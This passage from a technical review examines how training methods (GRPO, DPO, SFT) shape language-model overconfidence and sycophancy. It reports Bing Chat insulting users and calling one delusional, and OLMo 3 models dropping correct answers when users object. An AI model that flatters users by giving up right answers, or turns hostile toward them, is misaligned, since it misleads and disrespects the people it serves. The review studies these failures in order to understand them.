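*AlphaBet* repeated the test on GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion weights, which learned to search the news and forecast real events listed on the betting site Polymarket. Many of the questions had more than two possible outcomes. The researchers trained the model with a squared-error reward and with a logarithmic one, each with and without the division. Under both rewards, the division made both scores steadily worse, including the one not used in training, but hardly changed how often the model's top choice was right. Most of the damage was to the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, rather than to the model's ability to tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones. In these runs, the distortion always made the forecasts too extreme.

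Chat models mostly answer questions that already have an answer, and it's less clear that the division matters as much there. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the typical way to train stated confidence as using GRPO, with the division, to reward correctness minus a squared error. Each reply then contains its own answer, so a group can mix right and wrong replies. Since the same divisor applies to the whole group, the division mainly changes the size of the update and not its direction.

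But suppose the model gives the same answer every time it tries a question, and such answers are right 70% of the time. The replies in a group are then all right or all wrong, as in forecasting, so the bias should return. It would affect the questions on which the model has settled on one answer, where overconfidence is presumably most likely anyway. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and none of these experiments tests it.

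Training for conversation usually uses a learned reward model, whose scores are noisy. Suppose four replies to a prompt are equally good and the reward model scores them 2.00, 2.01, 1.99 and 2.00. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the second reply has an advantage of 1.41, the same as if the scores had been 2, 3, 1 and 2. GRPO would then strongly reinforce that reply because of noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of replies when the reward came from a learned model, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and free of noise. A model whose replies vary less must be giving some of them a higher probability, though variety is not the same as calibration.

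### Where the probability goes when training rejects an answer

DPO uses no advantage estimates, so the division can't affect it, but DPO can make a model too certain in another way. Each training pair contains a rejected answer, and the update lowers that answer's probability. Because probabilities add up to 1, the total probability of all other outputs must rise. Ren and Sutherland (2024) showed in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that most of this increase goes to whichever output was already most likely, which they call the squeezing effect.

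It comes from how a language model produces probabilities. The network gives every token a score, and the softmax function takes the exponential of each score and rescales the results to add up to 1. A training step that makes one token less likely lowers that token's score and raises each other token's score in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely of the other tokens gains the most. In the table, training repeatedly pushes down token D, with a step size of 1 applied directly to the scores.

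| Token | Before | After one step | After three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 69% | 88% |
| B | 25% | 20% | 8% |
| C | 14% | 10% | 3% |
| D (rejected) | 1% | 0.2% | 0.01% |

D had only one percentage point to lose, yet A gained 28. Nearly all of that came from B and C, which training had not rejected. If training had rejected A instead, the first step would have cut it from 60% to 45% and made the distribution flatter. The squeezing effect is therefore worst when the model was already unlikely to give the rejected answer. This is often the case in the original form of DPO, because people or other models wrote the answers in its fixed set of pairs. Answers sampled from the model itself tend to be ones it was likely to give.

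Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in small Pythia and Qwen1.5 models trained on 5,000 preference pairs. During DPO, the probability of the rejected answers fell, as intended, but so did the probability of the chosen answers and of every rephrasing they tracked. To find out where the probability had gone, they tracked the model's most likely token at each position in the chosen answer. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Supervised training on the chosen answers had raised the log-probability of those answers by less, from −130 to −90.

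The training was succeeding by DPO's own measure, since the gap between chosen and rejected answers kept widening. The loss depends only on the two answers in each pair. With unlimited data, the best policy would still be the reference policy reweighted by the preferences, which would not boost an answer merely because the model already gave it a high probability. So the pile-up of probability on such answers seems to come from how DPO trains the model towards that policy.

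To counter this, they trained the model on the rejected answers as well as the chosen ones before DPO, so that the rejected answers were no longer so unlikely. This weakened the squeezing effect. After four passes of DPO, the resulting model's replies beat the ordinary version's in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. The DPO stage was otherwise identical, but the extra training also changed the reference policy, which is part of the objective, so the improvement can't be credited to the method alone.

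Later work also identifies the updates as the cause. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes squeezing to oversized gradients from rejected answers that are already easy to tell apart from the preferred ones, rather than to an inherent flaw in preference training. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* attributes squeezing to updates that grow quickly in directions where the loss curves steeply, and proposes a different optimiser (the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes).

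Problems can appear in fewer than eight passes through the data. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 7 and 35 billion weights for no more than one pass. With DPO and a related algorithm, some runs got worse after about 1,000 steps, even though the gap between better and worse answers was still large. One warning sign was that the model began to concentrate its probability on fewer of its ten most likely tokens, as squeezing would predict. But another was that those ten tokens began to lose probability to all the others, so training for too long can evidently also make a model more erratic.

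None of these studies measured calibration. A higher probability for the model's favourite wording is overconfidence only if the content is no more likely to be right, and much of the variation between tokens is stylistic. The squeezing effect is a plausible way for DPO to inflate token probabilities, but that doesn't establish how much of the inflation in a real chat model it caused.

### Rewards decided by a coin

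Training with a random reward is another way to separate the effect of the method from that of the objective. If every answer has a 50% chance of earning a point, whatever it contains, all policies have the same expected reward, so without a KL penalty the objective favors none of them. If the model still changes in a consistent direction, the cause must be the algorithm combined with the model's initial tendencies.

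In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with random rewards. Its score on the MATH-500 test rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. The model already tended to reason in computer code that it couldn't run, and the share of solutions that did this rose from 65% to over 90%. Shao and colleagues concluded that training had amplified a habit from the model's original training that happened to help with mathematics. Other models, including Llama3 and OLMo2, often gained nothing.

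The researchers attributed this to clipping, which restricts how much a token's probability changes in one round of updates. With a limit of 20%, a token at 80% can rise to 96% before clipping takes effect, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Random rewards could therefore raise the probability of common tokens more than that of rare ones.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, tested this explanation by turning clipping off. They trained the same model with random rewards and tracked its entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many replies and low when it concentrates on a few. Entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it, so a standard part of the algorithm made the model more certain even though the rewards contained no information.

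However, Chen and colleagues found that the model's accuracy often improved without clipping and could get worse with it, so clipping can't account for the gains that Shao and colleagues reported. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in these runs, and they estimate that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as clipping's correction. They think random rewards help models that are already right most of the time, because fewer of the rewards then go to wrong answers.

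Random rewards change a model's certainty even without clipping. Chen and colleagues calculate that, in a simplified case with two options, the updates make a model more certain on average if the likelier option has a probability below about 82%, and less certain above that. Removing clipping can also make training unstable. One model trained without it improved from 65.6% to 76.6% accuracy on MATH-500 within 100 steps, but around step 150 its updates grew out of control and its performance collapsed.

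These results don't necessarily contradict Bereket and Leskovec's finding that clipping did no harm, because the two experiments measured different things. One measured entropy, which depends on the model's token probabilities, and the other measured the confidence the model stated in its forecasts. Bereket and Leskovec also used an informative reward, which would correct the model if clipping pushed its forecasts too high, while a random reward can't make that correction.

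Lower entropy also doesn't prove overconfidence, because a model that becomes more accurate should become more certain. Neither study measured calibration. But Chen and colleagues found that in one run on harder problems, the model became more certain without becoming more accurate, which is closer to the evidence needed to show that the method causes overconfidence. Few developers would reward a chat model by coin flip, but a noisy reward model could have a similar effect on prompts where its scores are only weakly related to which reply is better.

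### Supervised fine-tuning against reinforcement learning

Two studies compare supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning and may look like further evidence that the training method is the cause. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained Qwen3-4B on the same 35,000 examples with SFT, GRPO and DPO, then tested it on seven sets of questions. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, trained three sizes of Qwen3 with SFT and GRPO, using 500 examples for each task. Both studies measured token probabilities instead of stated confidence. The table gives the ECE, with accuracy in brackets.

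| Study and test | Starting model | SFT | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, 4B, average of seven tests | 0.163 (78%) | 0.034 (82%) | 0.135 (81%) | 0.117 (81%) |
| Yaldiz and colleagues, 1.7B, CommonsenseQA | 0.299 (67%) | 0.074 (69%) | 0.244 (74%) | – |
| Yaldiz and colleagues, 4B, CommonsenseQA | 0.210 (77%) | 0.088 (79%) | 0.170 (82%) | – |
| Yaldiz and colleagues, 8B, CommonsenseQA | 0.168 (81%) | 0.060 (81%) | 0.148 (84%) | – |

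SFT is far better calibrated in every row, but these comparisons changed the objective as well as the method. SFT used the log loss on the right answer, which favours calibrated probabilities, while GRPO rewarded only correctness, which favours certainty. DPO learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and in Xie and colleagues' version the rejected answer to a mathematics or trivia question was an empty reply. The results are therefore what we would expect if the objective were the cause. Xie and colleagues conclude that "training objectives fundamentally determine confidence reliability".

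The studies also don't show that GRPO or DPO made these models overconfident. The starting models were already fully tuned, including with reinforcement learning, and were overconfident before the experiments began. Xie and colleagues write that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability", but in their own figures the ECE fell under both, which they attribute to better accuracy. DPO did make the model slightly worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones (the AUC fell from 0.806 to 0.785), while GRPO left this about the same (0.809). It would be fairer to say that SFT repaired the overconfidence and that GRPO and DPO didn't.

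On trivia questions, the model's confidence moved towards both extremes after GRPO, so it was sometimes underconfident too. Xie and colleagues asked the model whether its answer was correct and took the probability of "Yes" as its confidence. For the half of the answers with the lowest confidence, that probability was about 1% or less, yet between 14% and 44% of them were right, depending on the group.

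Yaldiz and colleagues offer an explanation based on the training method. They sampled 64 replies to each question from the starting models and recorded the probability of the final answer token. That probability was above 99% in 95–100% of the replies, whether or not the answer was right. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that the model produces, and these models rarely produced a less certain one.

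They then swapped the model's reasoning for reasoning that led to a different answer. The model switched to the new answer in 92–100% of cases and was still almost certain of it. By the time it reaches the answer token, the model is apparently just repeating the conclusion it has already written, so the probability is weak evidence that the conclusion is right. This is another difference from the SFT models, which answered directly, without first writing the reasoning that makes an answer look certain.

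The shortage of less certain replies does limit sampling, but it probably wasn't decisive here. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right, so even if the models had produced suitably cautious replies, those replies would have received no extra reward. Yaldiz and colleagues reduced the overconfidence by changing the objective. They altered the loss on the answer token to push its probabilities towards an even split whenever the answer was wrong, which lowered the 8B model's ECE on CommonsenseQA from 0.148 to 0.106.

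### What the method leaves unexplained

Three of the four algorithms in Bereket and Leskovec's experiment produced calibrated forecasts, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the overconfidence. The bias comes from a division step in GRPO, which developers can remove without changing the reward. But removing it only helps if the reward favours honest probabilities, which is why Damani and colleagues' correctness-only model was overconfident even without the division.

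GRPO's division and DPO's squeezing effect also can't have made the early models overconfident, although both could have added to the problem in later ones. Kadavath and colleagues found badly miscalibrated probabilities in a model tuned with RLHF in 2022, and OpenAI published its charts for GPT-4 in 2023. DPO came after both of those models, and *DeepSeekMath* didn't introduce GRPO until 2024. Clipping is older, but it had no effect on calibration in the only one of these experiments that measured this.

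The case is weakest for contrarian behaviour, because none of these experiments includes a user who disagrees with the model. Ma, Zou and colleagues tested how models respond to users, but they changed the training pairs and kept the algorithm fixed. At most, one can say that inflated confidence from any cause makes a model harder to correct, so a model that GRPO had pushed from 70% to 99% confidence would reject some objections it should accept. That assumes the model acts on its stated confidence, which these experiments didn't check.

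## The case that supervised examples come first

Developers train a chat model to imitate example answers before they train it on preferences. According to a third view, this first stage makes models overconfident and contrarian, because most example answers have a confident tone and the model copies it along with the content. Preference training may then strengthen the existing habit.

By the strict definition, this is also a cause in the objective, since the objective includes the data. But the objective in question is SFT's, so a better reward model might not help much, because RLHF's optimal policy keeps the SFT model's probabilities as a factor. If an SFT model gives a flat reply 95% of the time and a hedged one 5%, and the reward model scores the hedged reply one point higher, the optimal policy at β = 0.5 still gives the flat reply 72% of the time.

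Supervised examples might teach overconfidence because the people who write them usually know the answer or look it up, so they rarely hedge. If writers give correct, unhedged answers to 100 questions and the model could have answered only 60 of them, training on the other 40 teaches it to sound sure when it doesn't know. Many example sets also contain only single questions and answers, so they never show a user correcting a mistake or an assistant accepting the correction.

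### The certainty of text-davinci-002

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post by the pseudonymous researcher janus, described mode collapse, the tendency of some models to concentrate on a few outputs, in text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model tuned to follow instructions. When janus asked "are bugs real?", the model gave almost the same reply every time, and it often assigned the next token a probability above 99%. If janus changed the reply partway through, the new continuation usually ended with much the same sentence.

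That reply said there was no single answer to the question. The model was nearly certain of its wording but expressed no certainty about bugs, so this isn't overconfidence about a fact. Random numbers are a better test because the right probabilities are known. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the original GPT-3 model, davinci, spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42. Text-davinci-002 put far more on 97 than on any other number. Across various prompts, it gave its top number a probability of roughly 10% to 70%, when an even spread would give each number about 1%. The bias remained even when the prompt said the number came from a fair die.

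Raising the temperature didn't fix this. At 1.4 the replies hardly changed, and at 1.9 they soon turned into nonsense. Kadavath and colleagues had corrected their model with a temperature of 2.5, but they only had to adjust the probabilities of a few answer letters. In ordinary text, a high temperature also raises the probability of thousands of tokens that make no sense.

The post originally blamed RLHF in its title. Janus then heard from several sources that text-davinci-002 had not been through RLHF, and published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. OpenAI soon confirmed this in a list of its models' training methods. It had used SFT on answers written by people and on model-written answers that human judges had rated 7 out of 7. The next version, text-davinci-003, did use RLHF, with PPO. Readers had confused the two methods partly because OpenAI had described the earlier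 one only as "similar but slightly different". (In a 2025 discussion, *openai lied about sft vs rlhf*, one commenter called this a lie, while another thought OpenAI had said nothing explicitly false.)

A follow-up, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, found more mode collapse in text-davinci-002 than in the RLHF model. It also found that RLHF models spread their probability more widely than base models in some cases. RLHF is evidently not necessary for this kind of certainty. However, comparing text-davinci-002 with davinci does not isolate the effect of SFT, because text-davinci-002 belonged to the later GPT-3.5 series and had a different base model.

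Human preferences also shaped the training, since judges had selected the model-written examples. Suppose 60% of the candidate answers are hedged and 40% are flat, and the judges select 15% of the hedged answers and 30% of the flat ones. Flat answers then make up 57% of the selected examples, and a model that imitates those examples perfectly will give flat answers at the same rate. If that model writes the candidates for another round, the share rises to 73%. Selection followed by imitation can therefore shift a model in much the same way as the factor exp(r/β) in RLHF.

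The certainty of text-davinci-002 may also have come from other models. A comment under the correction reports that Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, said the candidates came from "a mix of previously trained models", with very few from base models. If some of those models had been through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have learned its narrow habits by copying them.

### Bing Chat and its arguments

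Microsoft released Bing Chat, known as Sydney during development, in February 2023. Besides insisting on the wrong year, the chatbot disputed reports about itself. In one example collected in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #1*, it called an article about itself misleading, unfair and a hoax. In another, it insulted a user and denied that the user was a real person. Fortune (2023) reported that an earlier version had been just as hostile to a user in India months before the launch. When that user mentioned sharing screenshots, it replied, "You are either delusional or paranoid."

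ChatGPT rarely behaved like this. The writer Gwern Branwen suggested that training explained the difference, guessing that Bing Chat was a version of GPT-4 that Microsoft had hurriedly tuned on sample dialogues, without RLHF. ChatGPT had been public for less than three months, which left Microsoft little time to build a training process as complicated as RLHF. Microsoft's account of its safety work mentioned fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning, and Bing Chat repeated itself much as base models do.

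Part of this guess was right. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been using an early version of it. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about launching a model that needed more training, a story repeated in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service*. Branwen assumed the missing training was RLHF and later described the whole guess as confirmed. But the claim that Microsoft had skipped RLHF appears in neither the announcement nor the newspaper's account, so it is still an inference, though a plausible one.

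Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, and Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, disagreed about what the episode would mean if Branwen were right. Christiano had earlier argued that text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, was only modestly different from text-davinci-002, which wasn't. Habryka thought Bing Chat showed a much larger difference, between a product that a company could sell and one that it couldn't. Christiano replied that Microsoft had simply done the supervised training badly, since text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA were also trained without RLHF and neither had repeated itself so much.

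Habryka conceded that poor data might be the explanation, but offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix the problem with more supervised training and no RLHF, the failures would be much worse than ChatGPT's. Microsoft doesn't seem to have tried this. On 1 March, Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive working on Bing, said that its new chat modes used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models" as well as different prompts. Because the fine-tuning, RLHF and prompts all changed together, it's impossible to tell which one caused any improvement.

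Parakhin also offered an explanation for the arguments that has little to do with confident examples. In long conversations, a fault in the labels that separated the speakers meant that the model mixed up who had said what and continued whatever pattern it found. In Parakhin's words, "someone is arguing, most likely it will continue." On this account, Bing Chat was contrarian because it still predicted text as a base model does, and people in online quarrels seldom concede. Supervised training didn't cause the arguing, but it failed to stop it. Under either explanation, the behaviour would have existed before any preference training. To fix it, developers would need answers with more hedging if confident examples were the cause, or examples of long disputes handled well if the model was continuing a pattern.

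### Dolly and its base model

Controlled experiments are better evidence than a hurried product launch. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci, 2025) compared Pythia, a family of open base models, with Dolly, which Databricks made from Pythia by supervised tuning on about 15,000 examples written by its own employees. Dolly therefore had no preference training and was not trained on answers copied from another chat model.

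The models read sentences from medical research and decided whether each one claimed a direct cause, a conditional cause, a correlation or no relationship. All four models scored close to 25%, the accuracy of random guessing. The table also gives the average entropy of their probabilities, which is 1.39 if a model gives every option 25% and zero if it is certain of one option.

| Model | Accuracy | Entropy | ECE |
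|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 7B | 25.1% | 1.32 | 0.131 |
| Dolly 7B | 24.0% | 0.91 | 0.363 |
| Pythia 12B | 23.1% | 1.32 | 0.149 |
| Dolly 12B | 21.2% | 0.53 | 0.564 |

Neither Pythia model could do the task, and their nearly even probabilities reflected this. Dolly couldn't do it either but was much more certain. The option it favored also changed when the researchers reworded a sentence without changing its meaning. The KL divergence between its probabilities for different wordings was above 1.0, while some of the base models stayed below 0.15.

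Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues put more weight on a different comparison, between base models with an ECE of about 0.13 and a Qwen model with an ECE of 0.49. This is much weaker evidence, because Qwen comes from another family with different training data and may not have been tuned. They describe it as instruction-tuned but label it "qwen-7b-base" in their results. If it was a base model, it would count against their conclusion, because it would be overconfident without any tuning. The two Dolly pairs don't have these problems, but they cover only one tuning recipe and one task, on which none of the models had any useful knowledge.

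### Different examples and different training

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) varied the supervised stage in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*. They tuned LLaMA-7B on either Alpaca, a set of answers written by an OpenAI model, or OpenAssistant, whose answers came from volunteers. They sampled the sets down to the same size and trained for three passes over the examples. They tested the models on predicting ordinary text, completing facts from Wikipedia and answering MMLU questions.

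Tuning generally made calibration worse, and Alpaca worsened it more than OpenAssistant did. Zhu and colleagues think this is because Alpaca is less varied. An OpenAI model expanded it from only 175 starting tasks, and its answers are closer together in meaning than OpenAssistant's. They admit this is mostly intuition. The two sets also had different writers, so the cause may instead be that Alpaca's answers had a more uniformly confident tone. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but it shows that the choice of examples matters.

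It also found that the training method matters within SFT. LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of extra ones, did less harm than changing all the weights, even with the same examples and loss. Repeated passes through the data usually made matters worse. After one pass through OpenAssistant, the model was better calibrated on MMLU than LLaMA had been, but its calibration deteriorated quickly in later passes. A model that repeatedly sees the same answers can memorise them and become nearly certain, which is justified for the training questions but not for new ones.

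When Zhu and colleagues trained the Alpaca model further with PPO, its calibration didn't get noticeably worse, as we would expect if SFT had already caused most of the harm. But they used LoRA for PPO, and LoRA had also limited the harm from SFT, so PPO that updated all the model's weights might have changed calibration more.

### Teaching a format or teaching an answer

A multiple-choice question involves two kinds of uncertainty. The model may be unsure which option is right, and it may also be unsure whether to begin with a letter at all, since it could start with "Let's think" instead. He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, separate the two:

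P(answer) = P(answer, given the format) × P(format)

Suppose a base model starts its answer with a bracketed letter 20% of the time, and that letter is A in 70% of those cases. Its overall probability of starting with "(A)" is then 14%. Training could raise the 20% to nearly 100% and leave the 70% unchanged. The model would look far more confident in A, even though its preference for A over the other letters was the same. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt has the same effect without any training, and He and colleagues found that base models given such examples were well calibrated.

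One study tested what happens when training targets one kind of uncertainty or both. It used a very easy training task in which the question named an English word and the model had to choose the matching option. The study used LoRA to tune Llama-1 7B with six variants of SFT and DPO, then tested the tuned models on MMLU.

| Variant | What the training targeted | Result on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| SFT-Format | The opening bracket | Close to the base model given examples |
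| SFT-Choice | The letter | Overconfident |
| SFT-Mixed | Both | Overconfident |
| DPO-Format | Same letter, "(A)" preferred to "It's (A)" | Close to the base model given examples |
| DPO-Choice | Same format, different letters | Most overconfident |
| DPO-Mixed | Different format and letters | Overconfident |

Learning to reply in a particular form did no harm, but learning to pick the right answers to trivial questions made the model too sure of its answers to hard ones. He and colleagues first concluded that tuning confuses uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about the form of the reply. In the abstract of a later workshop version, they instead blamed the change in uncertainty about the answer. This explanation fits the results better, because SFT-Choice trained the model only on the answer letter and still caused overconfidence.

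Each answer was just a letter, so the examples had no confident tone for the model to copy. The model seems to have become certain because the task involved no real doubt. Raising the right letter's probability from 0.7 to 0.99 cuts the loss from 0.36 to 0.01, and a model that can always find the matching word is never penalised for the increase. The best model for this task is therefore certain, and its certainty is justified. Llama's certainty carried over to MMLU, which the training objective didn't cover.

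Tuning can also make models more certain in other languages. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found worse calibration after tuning in every language tested, including those unlikely to appear in the tuning data. But the study compared base models with existing instruction-tuned versions, which developers often give preference training as well, so the effect may not come from SFT alone. The same caveat applies to the finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that instruction tuning is the main driver of miscalibration.

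### When imitation improves calibration

One objection is that SFT sometimes improves calibration, as it did in the comparisons with GRPO on Qwen3. So imitation in itself can't be the problem. He et al. also found that SFT preserved the calibration of a version of Mistral 7B, and they cite earlier work in which fine-tuning taught a model to express its uncertainty in words.

The content of the examples can explain most of this. In the Qwen3 comparisons, the models trained on questions like those in the tests and could not always distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones, so the log loss favoured modest probabilities. The word-matching task did not favour modest probabilities in this way. A set of conversations with one polished answer to each prompt may not favour them much either, because it doesn't show how often a different answer would have been right.

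Developers can also change the target without rewriting the examples. In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) found that several open models lost calibration after instruction tuning, and that label smoothing during SFT could prevent this. Ordinary SFT treats the next token in the example as 100% correct. Label smoothing at a rate of 10% gives that token about 90% and splits the rest equally across the vocabulary, so complete certainty no longer gives the lowest loss. Label smoothing helped much less in some settings, which Huang and colleagues connect to the size of a model's internal layers and vocabulary.

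Smoothing leaves the tone of the examples unchanged, so its success suggests that SFT can inflate token probabilities whether or not the answers sound confident. Copying a confident voice would better explain stated confidence, which none of these supervised-only experiments measured. Nor did any of them compare training on confident and hedged versions of the same answers. There is therefore good evidence that SFT can make token probabilities overconfident, but only indirect evidence that a confident voice is the reason. For contrarian behaviour, there is little evidence beyond Bing Chat, and accounts of how it was trained are still partly guesswork.

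## Whether preference training adds the behaviour or inherits it

If supervised examples come first, preference training should mostly preserve habits that SFT taught. Two studies tested this on the same open model, OLMo 3 7B, and reached different results. The Allen Institute for AI released the model's weights from each stage of training, so anyone can compare the model just before and just after DPO. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found that DPO hardly changed how often the model gave in to users. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that DPO more than doubled the rate.

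Both studies measured yielding to objections, the opposite of contrarian behaviour. They are still relevant because both faults depend on how much weight a model gives an objection. If preference training can increase that weight, training on different preference data might reduce it.

### A small rise from a high start

Yang and colleagues tested three open models on three benchmarks after each main stage of training. SycEval tests models by disputing their correct answers in mathematics and medicine. In a set of questions by Perez and colleagues, users state their opinions first. ELEPHANT measures how much a model's advice protects the user's feelings. The table gives the sycophancy rates in percent.

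| Benchmark | Model | Base | SFT | Preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
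| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |
| | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |

In all nine comparisons, the SFT model's score was at least 92% of the preference-trained model's. Preference training raised the score in only four, by 4.2 points on average. But three of those four were for OLMo 3, the model in dispute, which became slightly more sycophantic on every benchmark.

The table doesn't show that SFT is the cause in every case either. On SycEval, all three base models scored higher than their SFT versions, although the base models gave many malformed answers that had to be filtered out. OLMo 3's score on the opinion questions rose most, by 11.7 points, in the last training stage, reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

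Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that separates agreeing with a user from disagreeing, then measured how strongly each training example activated it. The four highest-scoring datasets for every model came from SFT. OLMo 3 was trained on about 17 times as many SFT examples as preference pairs.

This is weaker evidence than the benchmarks. OLMo 3's highest-scoring dataset consists of arithmetic word problems about invented people, such as a beef farmer checking a news report, which don't seem sycophantic. Counting examples may also mislead, because DPO learns from the difference between the preferred and rejected answers, not from their average. The preferred answers scored slightly higher than the rejected ones in all three models.

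### A large rise from a low start

Blank and colleagues tested OLMo 3 on 1,000 MMLU questions, using eleven objections that didn't suggest a different answer, such as "Are you sure?" and "I checked the textbook and your answer is wrong." The model abandoned 12.5% of its correct answers after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after the final stage. DPO raised the rate for ten of the eleven objections. The other objection never made the model abandon a correct answer after SFT or DPO.

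The preference data may help explain why. For about half of the 260,000 pairs, the developers used delta learning, a shortcut in which a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every preferred answer and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer. No person or AI judged these pairs. For most of the rest, GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 models. When Blank and colleagues trained on the delta pairs alone, the rate reached 38.1%, compared with 21.1% for the judged pairs alone.

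The data contained almost no examples of the behaviour. Only 11 pairs had a user correcting a fact, and in those the preferred answer was the better-written one. An AI judge then looked for pairs in which exactly one answer endorsed a user's false claim. That answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time, so the labels mostly favoured correcting the user. This rules out the simplest version of the account by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, in which the model learns to agree because the training signal rewards agreement.

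Blank and colleagues filtered out up to 60,000 of the training pairs that best matched the change in the model's internal activity, but the model stayed about as sycophantic. They conclude that the signal behind the sycophancy is spread thinly over the whole dataset.

### Swapping the labels and changing the loss

The controls in the next table all start from an SFT checkpoint. The table shows the percentage of correct answers the model dropped, first when the objection named no answer and then when it named a wrong one.

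| Start and further training | No answer named | Wrong answer named |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, SFT checkpoint | 12.5 | 97.5 |
| + official DPO | 31.6 | 96.7 |
| + DPO on delta pairs | 38.1 | 98.7 |
| + DPO on delta pairs, labels swapped | 0.6 | 81.7 |
| + SFT on the preferred answers | 21.3 | 98.2 |
| + six other contrastive losses | 32.4–44.5 | 93.0–98.6 |
| Tülu 3, SFT checkpoint | 11.4 | 71.4 |
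| + official DPO | 7.0 | 61.2 |
| + DPO on delta pairs, Tülu 3 prompts | 27.0 | 59.7 |

Swapping the labels, so that the tiny model's answers became the preferred ones, cut the rate from 38.1% to 0.6%. (The paper's text gives the first figure as 35%.) The prompts, answers and loss were the same in both runs. The swap also damaged the model. Its MMLU accuracy fell from 56.3% after SFT to 39.3%, partly because a fifth of its answers contained no readable letter. Some of its firmness may therefore come from a weaker model's tendency to repeat itself.

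Imitation can't explain the result with the original labels, because Qwen3-32B itself dropped only 13.6% of its right answers and the student dropped 38.1%. DPO's loss offers an explanation. Suppose one model, C, writes every preferred answer and another, R, writes every rejected one. The reward that best accounts for the labels is then

r(x, y) = log p_C(y|x) − log p_R(y|x)

where each p is the probability that the model gives to the answer. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

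π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · [p_C(y|x)/p_R(y|x)]^(1/β)

If C gives some reply 2% of the time and R gives it 0.1% of the time, DPO with β = 1 multiplies the reply's weight by 20. By the same measure of yielding, Qwen3-32B is about 22 times as sycophantic as Qwen3-0.6B. DPO can therefore exaggerate a trait that is uncommon in both teachers if one has much more of it than the other.

SFT on the preferred answers, which has no second model to push away from, produced less than half of DPO's rise. Its step size was five times as large, so smaller steps are unlikely to explain the difference. The six other losses, which all contrast good answers with bad ones, matched or exceeded DPO. Two of those results are less reliable because almost half of the replies to objections had no readable answer with APO-Down, and more than a quarter had none with IPO. But ORPO reached 44.1% with hardly any unreadable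 replies.

To test the explanation further, Blank and colleagues trained 15 students on answers from different pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the students' rates (R² = 0.76). But larger models in this set were usually more sycophantic, so the ratio might reflect some other difference between large and small models.

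Two families break that link, and their results conflict. In OLMo 2, the 7B model yields more than the 32B. The student trained to prefer the 7B's answers dropped 17.9% of its right answers, and the one trained to prefer the 32B's dropped 11.9%, as the sycophancy ratio predicts. In Qwen3, the 4B model yields slightly more than the 14B, at 6.7% against 5.3%. But the student trained to prefer the 4B's answers dropped only 6.6% of its right answers, while the one trained to prefer the 14B's dropped 24.5%, the reverse of the predicted order. The choice of teacher clearly matters, but the student may pick up more from it than its sycophancy.

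### Bare objections and named answers

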